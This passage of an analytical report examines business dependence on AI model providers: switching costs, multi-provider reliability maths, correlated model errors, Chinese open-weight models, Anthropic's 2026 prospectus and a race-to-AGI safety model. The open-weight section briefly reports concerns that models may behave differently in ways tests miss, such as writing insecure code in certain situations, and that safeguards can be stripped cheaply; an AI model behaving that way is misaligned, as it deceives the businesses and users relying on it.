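Congress could settle the question of remote access, but perhaps not in customers' favour. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' use of restricted technology over the internet. If the bill became law, an order like the one in June would be much easier to defend in court. A rule requiring notice before a shutdown, or time to move work to another model, would protect customers better. The June order and the agreement that ended it provided neither.

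## Whether using several AI providers reduces the risk

Customers cannot count on a lab or a government to warn them before a model becomes unavailable, so many have looked for replacements in advance. In 2026 companies spread their work across several labs, opened accounts with second suppliers and learned to run open-weight models on their own servers. These precautions help only if a company can switch quickly and the second model still runs when the first one stops.

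### Gateways, routers and spare models

An AI gateway is software that passes requests from a company's applications to the labs' models and returns the answers. Engineers can then change the model by editing one line of code. A router, often part of a gateway, picks a model for each request. It might send simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or try a second lab when the first does not respond.

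Routing tasks to different models can save a lot of money. Databricks, a data software company with its own gateway, built a test from its engineers' coding work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 89% of the tasks, but Luna cost an average of $0.05 per task and Opus $1.62, according to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

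A company that uses a router to send each job to the cheapest suitable model may still have no backup for that job. It also has to check that another model does the work well enough and that the model's supplier could handle the extra requests. In 2025, for example, Windsurf could not buy enough Claude capacity from suppliers other than Anthropic.

### What has to change with the model

A new model's answers may be longer, less accurate or in a format that the rest of the software cannot read, so engineers often have to rewrite the prompts.

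Tools cause more trouble when an application switches models. Many applications let a model use tools, for example to search a customer database or issue a refund. Models differ in when they use a tool and what they enter into it, so a new model might issue a refund before checking the order. The code that gives a model its instructions and controls its tools is called a harness. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, thinks the harness now affects results more than the choice among the best models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Box tests models and harnesses together to find pairs that work.

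A company that has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on its own examples, has to repeat that training when it switches to another model. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for an agent that helps shoppers find products, but later decided to fine-tune less, partly because the work needs specialists and has to be repeated for each new model.

The company then has to run the new model on past cases, compare the results with the old model's and fix whatever got worse. If the model comes from a new supplier, security and legal staff also have to approve it. They need to know where the supplier stores the company's data, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains on it. A company can get these approvals long before it needs them, which is a good reason to sign a contract with a second supplier even if it rarely uses that supplier's models.

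In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026), the technology entrepreneur Stephen Messer compares dependence on an AI provider with dependence on Oracle's databases. Companies could move ordinary database queries to another supplier, but they had written years of business rules in a language that only Oracle's software could run. An AI customer can avoid some of this dependence by keeping its prompts, tests and harness in a form that works with several labs.

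### How long a replacement takes

In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in a production system, one that staff or customers already used, in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of all respondents, 47% said yes. Marshall gives their answers about how it went:

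| Result of the replacement | Share of respondents whose company replaced a model |
|---|---|
| Needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Needed more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| Needed almost no extra effort | 13% |
| New model performed as well or better | 55% |
| Performance dropped and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

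These percentages are probably less exact than they look. People choose whether to take part in VentureBeat's surveys, and the June survey on the same subject had only 101 respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. In August, 162 companies answered a question about their main platform. If October's survey was about as large as August's, only about 76 people described a replacement, and chance alone could move the 70% figure by about 10 percentage points either way. Even so, most replacements are unlikely to have been nearly effortless.

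The survey may understate the work of changing suppliers. VentureBeat asked about any new model, so the answers would include moves from one version of Claude to the next, which need no new contract or security approval. The follow-up answers also leave out companies that found the job too daunting to start. But a company that had suddenly lost its model would work faster than one making a planned upgrade, and would accept worse results for a while. VentureBeat did not ask which parts companies had reworked or whether they used a gateway, so its figures cannot show how much time gateways save.

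Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 less than three weeks after the June 2026 suspension. A company that needed more than a month to change models would have had Fable back before it finished switching. A second contract would have made no difference to that company if it had done none of the engineering in advance.

### Many models, one for each job

Other surveys suggest that companies already have many alternatives. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies, and 81% said they used at least three model families in testing or production. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 68%. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, note that the sample was not random and that their firm invests in OpenAI. A survey by F5, which sells software for managing application traffic, found an average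 of seven models per organisation, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026).

These results fit VentureBeat's because a company can use seven models and still have only one that can do a particular job. It might use Claude for programming, GPT for customer service and Gemini for searching documents. If Claude went offline, the customer service system would keep working, but the programmers would have to find another model.

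Some AI models can be much harder for a company to replace than others. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could leave most of its Chinese models almost immediately but would need about six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Usage figures can also make companies look more flexible than they are. Databricks counts every provider that an active customer has used since 20 July 2026, so a company that tried a second lab once in late July would still count as using two in November. Le Fil IA reports that Claude Opus 5.5 went from 7.2% to 38% of the proprietary-model traffic on Databricks' gateway in six weeks, but some of that traffic may have come from customers who were already using older Claude models and so stayed with the same lab. A programmer who reads every answer can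 change models in seconds, whereas an application that runs unattended needs testing first.

Companies tend to build on fewer platforms than they use. In VentureBeat's August data on platforms for coordinating AI agents, 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform called it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Spending on models is concentrated too. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through APIs goes to Anthropic and 31% to OpenAI.

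Using more models can make an application less reliable. A second model reduces the risk of failure only if it can take over the first one's job. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select the relevant information and then sends the prompt to a larger one. If an application needs two models, and each is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, the application fails about 2% of the time.

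### How often two providers would fail together

Suppose a company can switch instantly between two providers, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). That is less than an hour a year, compared with nearly 88 hours for a single provider.

Real failures often have a common cause. Reliability engineers, who face the same problem with backup pumps and generators, use a simple calculation called the beta-factor model. Let q be the fraction of time that each provider is unavailable, and β the share of that time due to causes that affect both. Then:

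both unavailable = βq + ((1−β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If a fifth of failures share a cause, the result is 0.2 × 0.01 + (0.8 × 0.01)² = 0.002064, or about 0.21%. That is roughly 20 times the figure for independent providers, and almost all of it comes from shared causes.

The model also shows how little a third provider adds if the shared causes affect it too:

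| Share of failures with a common cause | Hours a year with neither of two providers | Hours a year with none of three providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | Less than 0.01 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 44.0 | 43.8 |

A second provider is still well worth having when 20% of failures share a cause, because it cuts the time without service by nearly 80%. But a company with two should try to make them more independent before paying for a third. The 20% is only an example, and a customer could estimate its own figure by checking how often its providers' past outages overlapped, although a few years of records would contain very few of the rare, long failures that do the most harm.

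### What providers have in common

A customer can lose access to several providers at once if it buys their models through the same cloud. Microsoft sells both Claude and OpenAI's models, so an Azure failure could cut off a customer that buys both there. Buying one directly from its lab, or through another cloud, would reduce this risk. A gateway that handles every request can also cut off all providers if it breaks, so engineers need a way to bypass it.

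Labs also compete for the same scarce chips, many of them from Nvidia. A shortage could leave every lab without capacity for new customers, though existing models would keep running. Labs can also run out of capacity when one of them fails and its customers all turn to the others. Many of OpenAI's customers approached Anthropic during the crisis of November 2023. A customer that has reserved capacity with a second lab is much safer than one that only has an account there.

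Governments can hold back models from several labs at once, as US officials did in June 2026 with Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Customers could still use both labs' older models, so a company that needs continuity more than the newest abilities may be safer building on an older model. But labs retire old models, so this protects the company only for a while.

### When different models make the same mistakes

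Two models can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer, even when both are working normally. Researchers call the wide use of one algorithm, or of very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains their finding that a shared system can look like the best choice to each user but leave everyone worse off than if they had relied on less accurate but independent judgements.

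Suppose two employers use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, and it overrates some and overlooks others. One employer hires the top applicant, and the other hires the next one on the same list. If the second employer had made its own list, it might have noticed a strong applicant whom the algorithm missed. Each employer may still prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate than the employer's own staff.

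Using models from different labs would solve this problem if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more answers to choose from, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

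Two models agreed more often when they came from the same company, but accuracy made a bigger difference. In the first set, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed more than 13 points more often. So a customer that replaces one leading lab's model with another's may get less variety than it would expect from the different brands.

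Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people answering independently often choose the same ones. If a test's answer key contains mistakes, good models will also be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for judging independence. The models in the study are also now old. But Kim and colleagues found in a hiring simulation that the agreement has practical effects. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

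*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions about real events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar methods of tuning models to be helpful. But the measure makes forecasters look more alike than they are, because everyone's error depends on the same outcome. Two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1.

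A second lab can keep a service running during an outage even if its models make the same mistakes as the first lab's. Shared mistakes matter more when a company uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A company that wants to catch errors needs some checks by people or ordinary software.

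The AI model that best replaces another is therefore often the least useful for checking it, because similar models are easier to switch between but more likely to make the same mistakes. IBM could easily use AMD's version of Intel's processor as a second source, but that version would also have had any flaw in Intel's design.

### Open-weight models in reserve

Open-weight models protect customers from shutdowns and price rises better than any contract can, because the developer cannot switch off a model or raise its price once a company has downloaded it. In Dunham's *The case for keeping your AI options open* (2026), Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Canadian lab that offers both open and closed models, describes this as the customer controlling the "off switch".

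A company that falls back on an open-weight model may lose little quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. It also estimates that open models take about four months to match closed ones on the length of tasks they can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its comparison uses other organisations' data. A company that could manage with closed models from four months earlier would therefore lose little by switching to an open one, though it would have to adapt its application.

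Many companies already use open-weight models every day. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that these models handled 56% of the traffic on a gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel in August 2026. Menlo Ventures estimates that they account for 19% of business use and 4% of spending. The two estimates cover different customers, and open models' share of spending is low partly because they are cheap. Using an open model regularly also helps prepare a company for an emergency, because the company learns where the model falls short while it can still choose another.

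Running a large model requires chips, and a company that keeps them only for emergencies pays for equipment it hardly uses. If it waits to rent chips until its lab fails, it may have to compete for them with the lab's other customers. Some businesses may already have spare capacity. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of companies running AI in production said the AI chips they used were idle at least half the time.

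Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which worries some American politicians. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb, for example, uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

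The chairs compare this with the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs expect Chinese developers to win customers with low prices and then tighten the terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

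That would limit a customer's access to future models but would not disable the copy it already has. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash have no contracts with Chinese developers and pay them nothing. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash's six-month estimate supports the chairs' warning that removal can be slow. But companies also need weeks or months to leave American models, so the estimate reflects how deeply DoorDash built the model into its systems more than where the model came from.

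The security argument is harder to answer. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A company can control where a model runs and still fail to notice that it writes insecure code in certain situations. This risk matters far more for a power grid than for a holiday booking. The committees also point out that people can remove the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. That is dangerous, but attackers can download the model whether or not Airbnb uses it.

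Customers may not know they depend on a Chinese model. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of responding companies could not confidently say which of their models were open-weight. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would help buyers judge whether two products would fail together, wherever the models come from.

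They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A federal contractor whose only backup was a Chinese model could then lose it to a government order, one of the risks the backup was meant to protect against. An American open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, would be a safer backup, even if it did the job less well.

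Open models may also be less independent of closed models than they appear. The chairs say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, some open models could have learned mistakes from the closed models they are supposed to replace.

### When one provider is enough

Using a second provider costs a company money even when nothing goes wrong. Its engineers have to maintain two sets of prompts and tests while new flagship models keep coming out, roughly one a week since May 2026 by Databricks' count. The company also has to trust another supplier with its data and may lose discounts by splitting its spending. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers' products when available, citing trust, easy integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing.

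In the earlier example, where a fifth of failures shared a cause, a second provider reduced the time without service from about 88 hours a year to 18. If keeping it ready costs $200,000 a year, then as a rough guide it is worth the money if the 70 hours avoided would have cost more than about $2,900 each on average. A hospital or a payment company might lose far more than that in an hour, while a marketing team could probably wait or do the work by hand. This average doesn't account for the danger of one very long failure. A small company whose only product needs a particular model might not survive a month without it, even if such a failure is unlikely.

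One provider is also the better choice where a weaker model could do harm. If only one model is accurate enough to help check drug doses, a clinic should return to its manual procedure when that model is unavailable. Switching automatically to a model that nobody has tested for the job would be more dangerous than a delay.

A company that stays with one lab can still prepare cheaply for a switch. It can keep its own copies of its prompts and test cases, avoid fine-tuning where a prompt works nearly as well, and run the tests on a competitor's model a few times a year. The company will then know whether switching would take a few days or six months, although these steps will not keep its service running on the day the lab fails.

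## What Anthropic's 2026 prospectus shows about its own dependence

Anthropic relies on a few much larger companies for computing capacity, investment and nearly half its sales. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains these ties to investors. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it in November. Many of the 2025 figures first became public through a confidential draft that Reuters obtained in September.

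Anthropic has since sold the shares. On 17 November, it and some existing shareholders were offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's third amendment. Anthropic (2026) announced a day later that they were offering 980 million at $83, and the banks running the sale then exercised an option to buy another 147 million. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) calls it the biggest public share offering ever. The sale closed on 20 November and raised $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company.

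Seven companies also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic). All seven make chips or sell computing capacity, so they gain when Anthropic spends more on compute. But their investment is only about 3% of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

### Four roles for the same partners

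Google, like Amazon, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with compute, distributes its models and competes with it. Microsoft now does all four as well, on a smaller scale.

| Role | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | About $18 billion invested | Bought shares in November; also had a $10 billion option in October | Bought shares in November; agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion |
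| Compute supplier | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | About $121.3 billion | $31.4 billion in the September draft |
| Distributor | Bedrock | Vertex AI | Azure and Copilot |
| Competitor | Nova models | Gemini models | Its own models, and OpenAI's |

Anthropic's compute depends on Google more than their contract suggests. Under an April 2026 deal, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's specialised AI chips, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. A fault or shortage affecting those chips could therefore disrupt the capacity Anthropic gets through both companies.

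Amazon has linked its investment to its role as a supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found a credit line in Amazon's accounts that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The credit line would close in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. If Amazon finished its data centres late, Anthropic would have to wait for both the capacity and the credit.

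OpenAI has depended even more heavily on a single partner. Cape Fear Advisors cite leaked accounts in which about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

### Sales through other companies' clouds

Anthropic made $2.16 billion in sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. That was 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of these sales.

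The share has since started to fall. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the figure for the first nine months was 44%, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. The 2026 figures may also include sales through Microsoft, in which case Amazon and Google's share has fallen further.

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a cost of about $16. If it subtracted the fee from revenue instead, it would report about $84 of revenue and the same profit.

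OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's accounting method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require the method because it sets the price and provides the service. The difference was only $351 million in 2025. If the fee stayed at 16%, the difference would have been about $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so OpenAI's estimate of the difference is plausible. That is large enough to affect comparisons of the two labs' sales.

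Amazon and Google also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60% of that was due through the two companies, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hold up its cash even when it contracts directly with the customer.

That was a small risk at the time, because about $545 million was due through Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had $20.3 billion of cash and short-term investments. The sums are larger now, since one month of cloud sales at the third-quarter rate is worth about $2.3 billion.

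### What partners can see and withhold

龙 reports that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic told investors that this could affect how much computing capacity the cloud companies give it and how hard they promote its models. A cloud company could, for example, see what a large customer pays for Claude and offer its own model for slightly less.

Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic has at times asked cloud companies for more compute than they were willing to supply, and that its contracts do not guarantee it will get compute when it wants it. He does not report that any of these companies held capacity back to help their own models. Chips were scarce for everyone, so an ordinary shortage could explain the shortfall.

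Anthropic nevertheless calls these partnerships a competitive advantage. The cloud companies already sell to a huge number of businesses, and Anthropic argues that no organisation could easily reach as many customers by itself.

Anthropic's sales figures give this argument some support. Between 2024 and 2025, revenue through Amazon and Google grew about 17-fold, from roughly $124 million to $2.16 billion, while the rest of its revenue grew about ninefold. Some cloud customers would have bought directly anyway, so the comparison overstates what the partners added, but a 16% fee still looks reasonable for sales that grew this quickly.

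Amazon and Google also have good reasons not to put too much pressure on Anthropic, because they would lose fees and compute sales and reduce the value of their shares in the company. These incentives protect Anthropic from a partner trying to ruin it, but less so from one that gives its own models priority for scarce chips.

### Customers who can leave

Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Anthropic did not name them, but *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats some investors' guess that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools also offer competing models, so if the guess is right, their users could switch away from Claude without changing tools.

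Anthropic's business has since grown so much that two customers spending $550 million a year would supply only a small share of its revenue. A customer would have had to spend about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2026 to supply 12% of revenue for that period. In the year to September, about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million, and more than 1,900 each brought in at least $1 million.

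Many of Anthropic's customers can still leave at short notice, and usage fees made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, Anthropic's backlog was only $10.8 billion, Kahn reports. That is about eight weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multiyear contracts with a fixed minimum spend.

Customers' freedom to change how much they use has so far worked in Anthropic's favour. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. These customers can also cut their spending quickly, particularly if a competitor offers a similar model for less.

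### Why the compute totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $54.6 billion to $895.4 billion. They come from different dates and count different things.

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | End of 2025 | Hosting and compute purchases that Anthropic could not cancel |
| More than $417 billion | Early 2026 | Long-term commitments |
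| At least $518 billion | September draft | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, including chip leases and some contracts it could cancel |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases only |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, including those signed after September |

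Anthropic's September draft listed $518 billion of commitments, including about $161.2 billion of equipment leases linked to Broadcom, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Without those leases, the September total would be about $357 billion, well below October's $475 billion, so its commitments did not shrink between the two months.

The increase from $750 billion to $895.4 billion in a week is harder to explain. Some of it came from new or larger contracts, including one with Google that grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The $895.4 billion total may also cover more kinds of contract. That total is the best measure of what Anthropic has promised overall, but a poor guide to what it must pay soon, because the payments are spread over about two decades.

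The $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030 averages about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than half to cover that average, even if the company had no other expenses.

### How far revenue could fall

Mowshowitz notes that before Anthropic published its full third-quarter results, Bloomberg reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The amended prospectus gave higher figures for both. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and donations. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

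If costs stay fixed, the fall in revenue that wipes out the profit is the same as the margin:

| | First reported | Amended prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 11% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.85 billion | $2.54 billion |
| Costs | $14.95 billion | $14.41 billion |
| Fall in revenue that removes the profit | 11% | 15% |

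In practice, some costs would fall too. If customers used Claude less, Anthropic would need fewer chips and could let some of its short-term compute contracts expire. It spent $5.0 billion on these contracts in the third quarter. If it cut all of that spending, revenue could fall by about 44% before the adjusted profit disappeared.

A price war would leave Anthropic less room to cut costs than a fall in usage would. If it lowered its prices by 15% and usage stayed the same, it would lose as much revenue as it would from a 15% fall in usage, but it would still need just as many chips as before. The 15% figure is therefore a fair guide to how well Anthropic could withstand lower prices, but it understates how well the company could withstand a loss of usage. Anthropic could also save money by training fewer new models, at the risk of falling behind other labs.

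Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in dedicated infrastructure that it calls Anthropic Direct (Nolan). If the same chips cost $3.5 billion a quarter under long contracts instead of $5.0 billion, its adjusted margin would rise from 15% to about 24%, and it could withstand a bigger price cut. But it could no longer drop those chips if usage fell, so a 24% fall in revenue would eliminate its profit, compared with 44% with short-term compute.

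### Cash, cancellations and resale

Anthropic's reported losses make it look much shorter of cash than it is. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. When Anthropic's shares rise, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the same period, partly because of when customers paid and when its own bills fell due.

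At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line. The November share sales added about $117.6 billion before fees, for a total of roughly $264 billion.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue stays at $68 billion a year, and it pays the $447.5 billion of commitments due by the end of 2030 plus an assumed $20 billion a year for everything else. Leaving out tax and interest, it would take in about $288 billion over four and a quarter years and spend about $533 billion. It would enter 2031 with around $20 billion left and about $448 billion still to pay in later years.

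Anthropic could therefore survive several years without growth, which few companies with such large commitments could do. It also doesn't need to keep growing at its recent pace, because in this example average revenue of about $125 billion a year, less than twice the third-quarter rate, would cover its costs to the end of 2030. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter. The greater danger is that Anthropic signs more contracts on the assumption that demand will keep rising. Mowshowitz expects it to need still more compute.

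Cancelling contracts would help Anthropic only a little. About 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was money that it either could not avoid by cancelling or had to pay however little it used, which left roughly $104 billion that it might avoid. Its contract with Google requires payment regardless of use: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

Anthropic can leave its compute contracts with SpaceX more easily than its others. They could be worth up to $84.5 billion by 2029, so they probably make up most of what Anthropic can cancel. But SpaceX can end the main contract just as easily, which makes it one of Anthropic's least secure sources of compute.

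Anthropic might be able to pass unwanted capacity to another company, if its contracts allow it. Nvidia's chips would probably be the easiest to pass on because so much AI software already runs on them. Fewer companies are set up to use the Google and Amazon chips that Anthropic relies on heavily. Google and Amazon know those chips best, but they would have little reason to pay a high price for capacity that Anthropic already owed them money for.

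Some of the risk would fall on Anthropic's partners. One company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying for the lease, Broadcom could have to repay the debt it guaranteed.

That guarantee protects the lenders more than it protects Anthropic. Franzen reports that if Anthropic fails to meet some obligations, it could be in default on other agreements, which could threaten its access to essential resources. So it could not safely stop paying for one expensive lease while keeping the rest of its compute. It would have to negotiate with several suppliers at once, including some that also own its shares and sell its models.

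## How commercial dependence affects safety decisions, 2023 to 2026

Large bills and powerful partners could affect how carefully a lab develops its models. Some people expect investors and fixed costs to push a lab into releasing models too soon. Others think customers and investors make a lab more careful, because an accident would cost them money. Another worry is that once enough businesses depend on a lab, no government will dare to stop it.

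Events since 2023 give each view some support, but they are hard to interpret because labs also react to competitors, politicians and what they learn about their own models.

### A model of the race to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) shows how competition could lead developers to take risks that leave all of them worse off.

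In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a competitor's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

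Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

εse/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

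If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own skill or everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
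| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and greater enmity between them both raise the risk here. The risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's skill, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak takes chances to catch up, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts its precautions.

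The risk falls when skill matters more than the speed gained by cutting corners. Raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the figures for two teams with full enmity to 0%, 33% and 42%. When μ is high and teams know only their own skill, adding teams can even make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to take risks.

The model assumes one race with one winner, that precautions always slow developers down, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Real labs release many AI models and can learn from small accidents. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable, and therefore easier to sell. The percentages therefore don't measure the actual danger, but the model is useful for working out which changes would make a race worse.

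### What investors and bills add

The model doesn't include investors or suppliers, but they could affect e, which measures how much a lab minds losing. A lab that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute may be unable to pay if a competitor takes its customers. If such commitments raised e from 0.5 to 1 in a race between two teams, the risk would rise from 0% to 50% when nobody knew any team's skill, and from 56% to 67% when each team knew its own.

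In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to limit hostility between AI developers by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise would be far harder now that Oracle and other suppliers have borrowed money in expectation of OpenAI's future payments.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they lose less than either lab would if its rival won. In the model, that would make them want a safer race. But all three also sell chips or computing capacity to labs, and they profit when both labs spend more.

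### What the labs promised to do about careless competitors

The clearest change in a lab's safety promises came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing the most serious risks from its models.

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the pause covered both development and deployment. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was well short of a danger threshold or already had the safeguards required above that threshold. If Anthropic could not add those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

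A footnote in that version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

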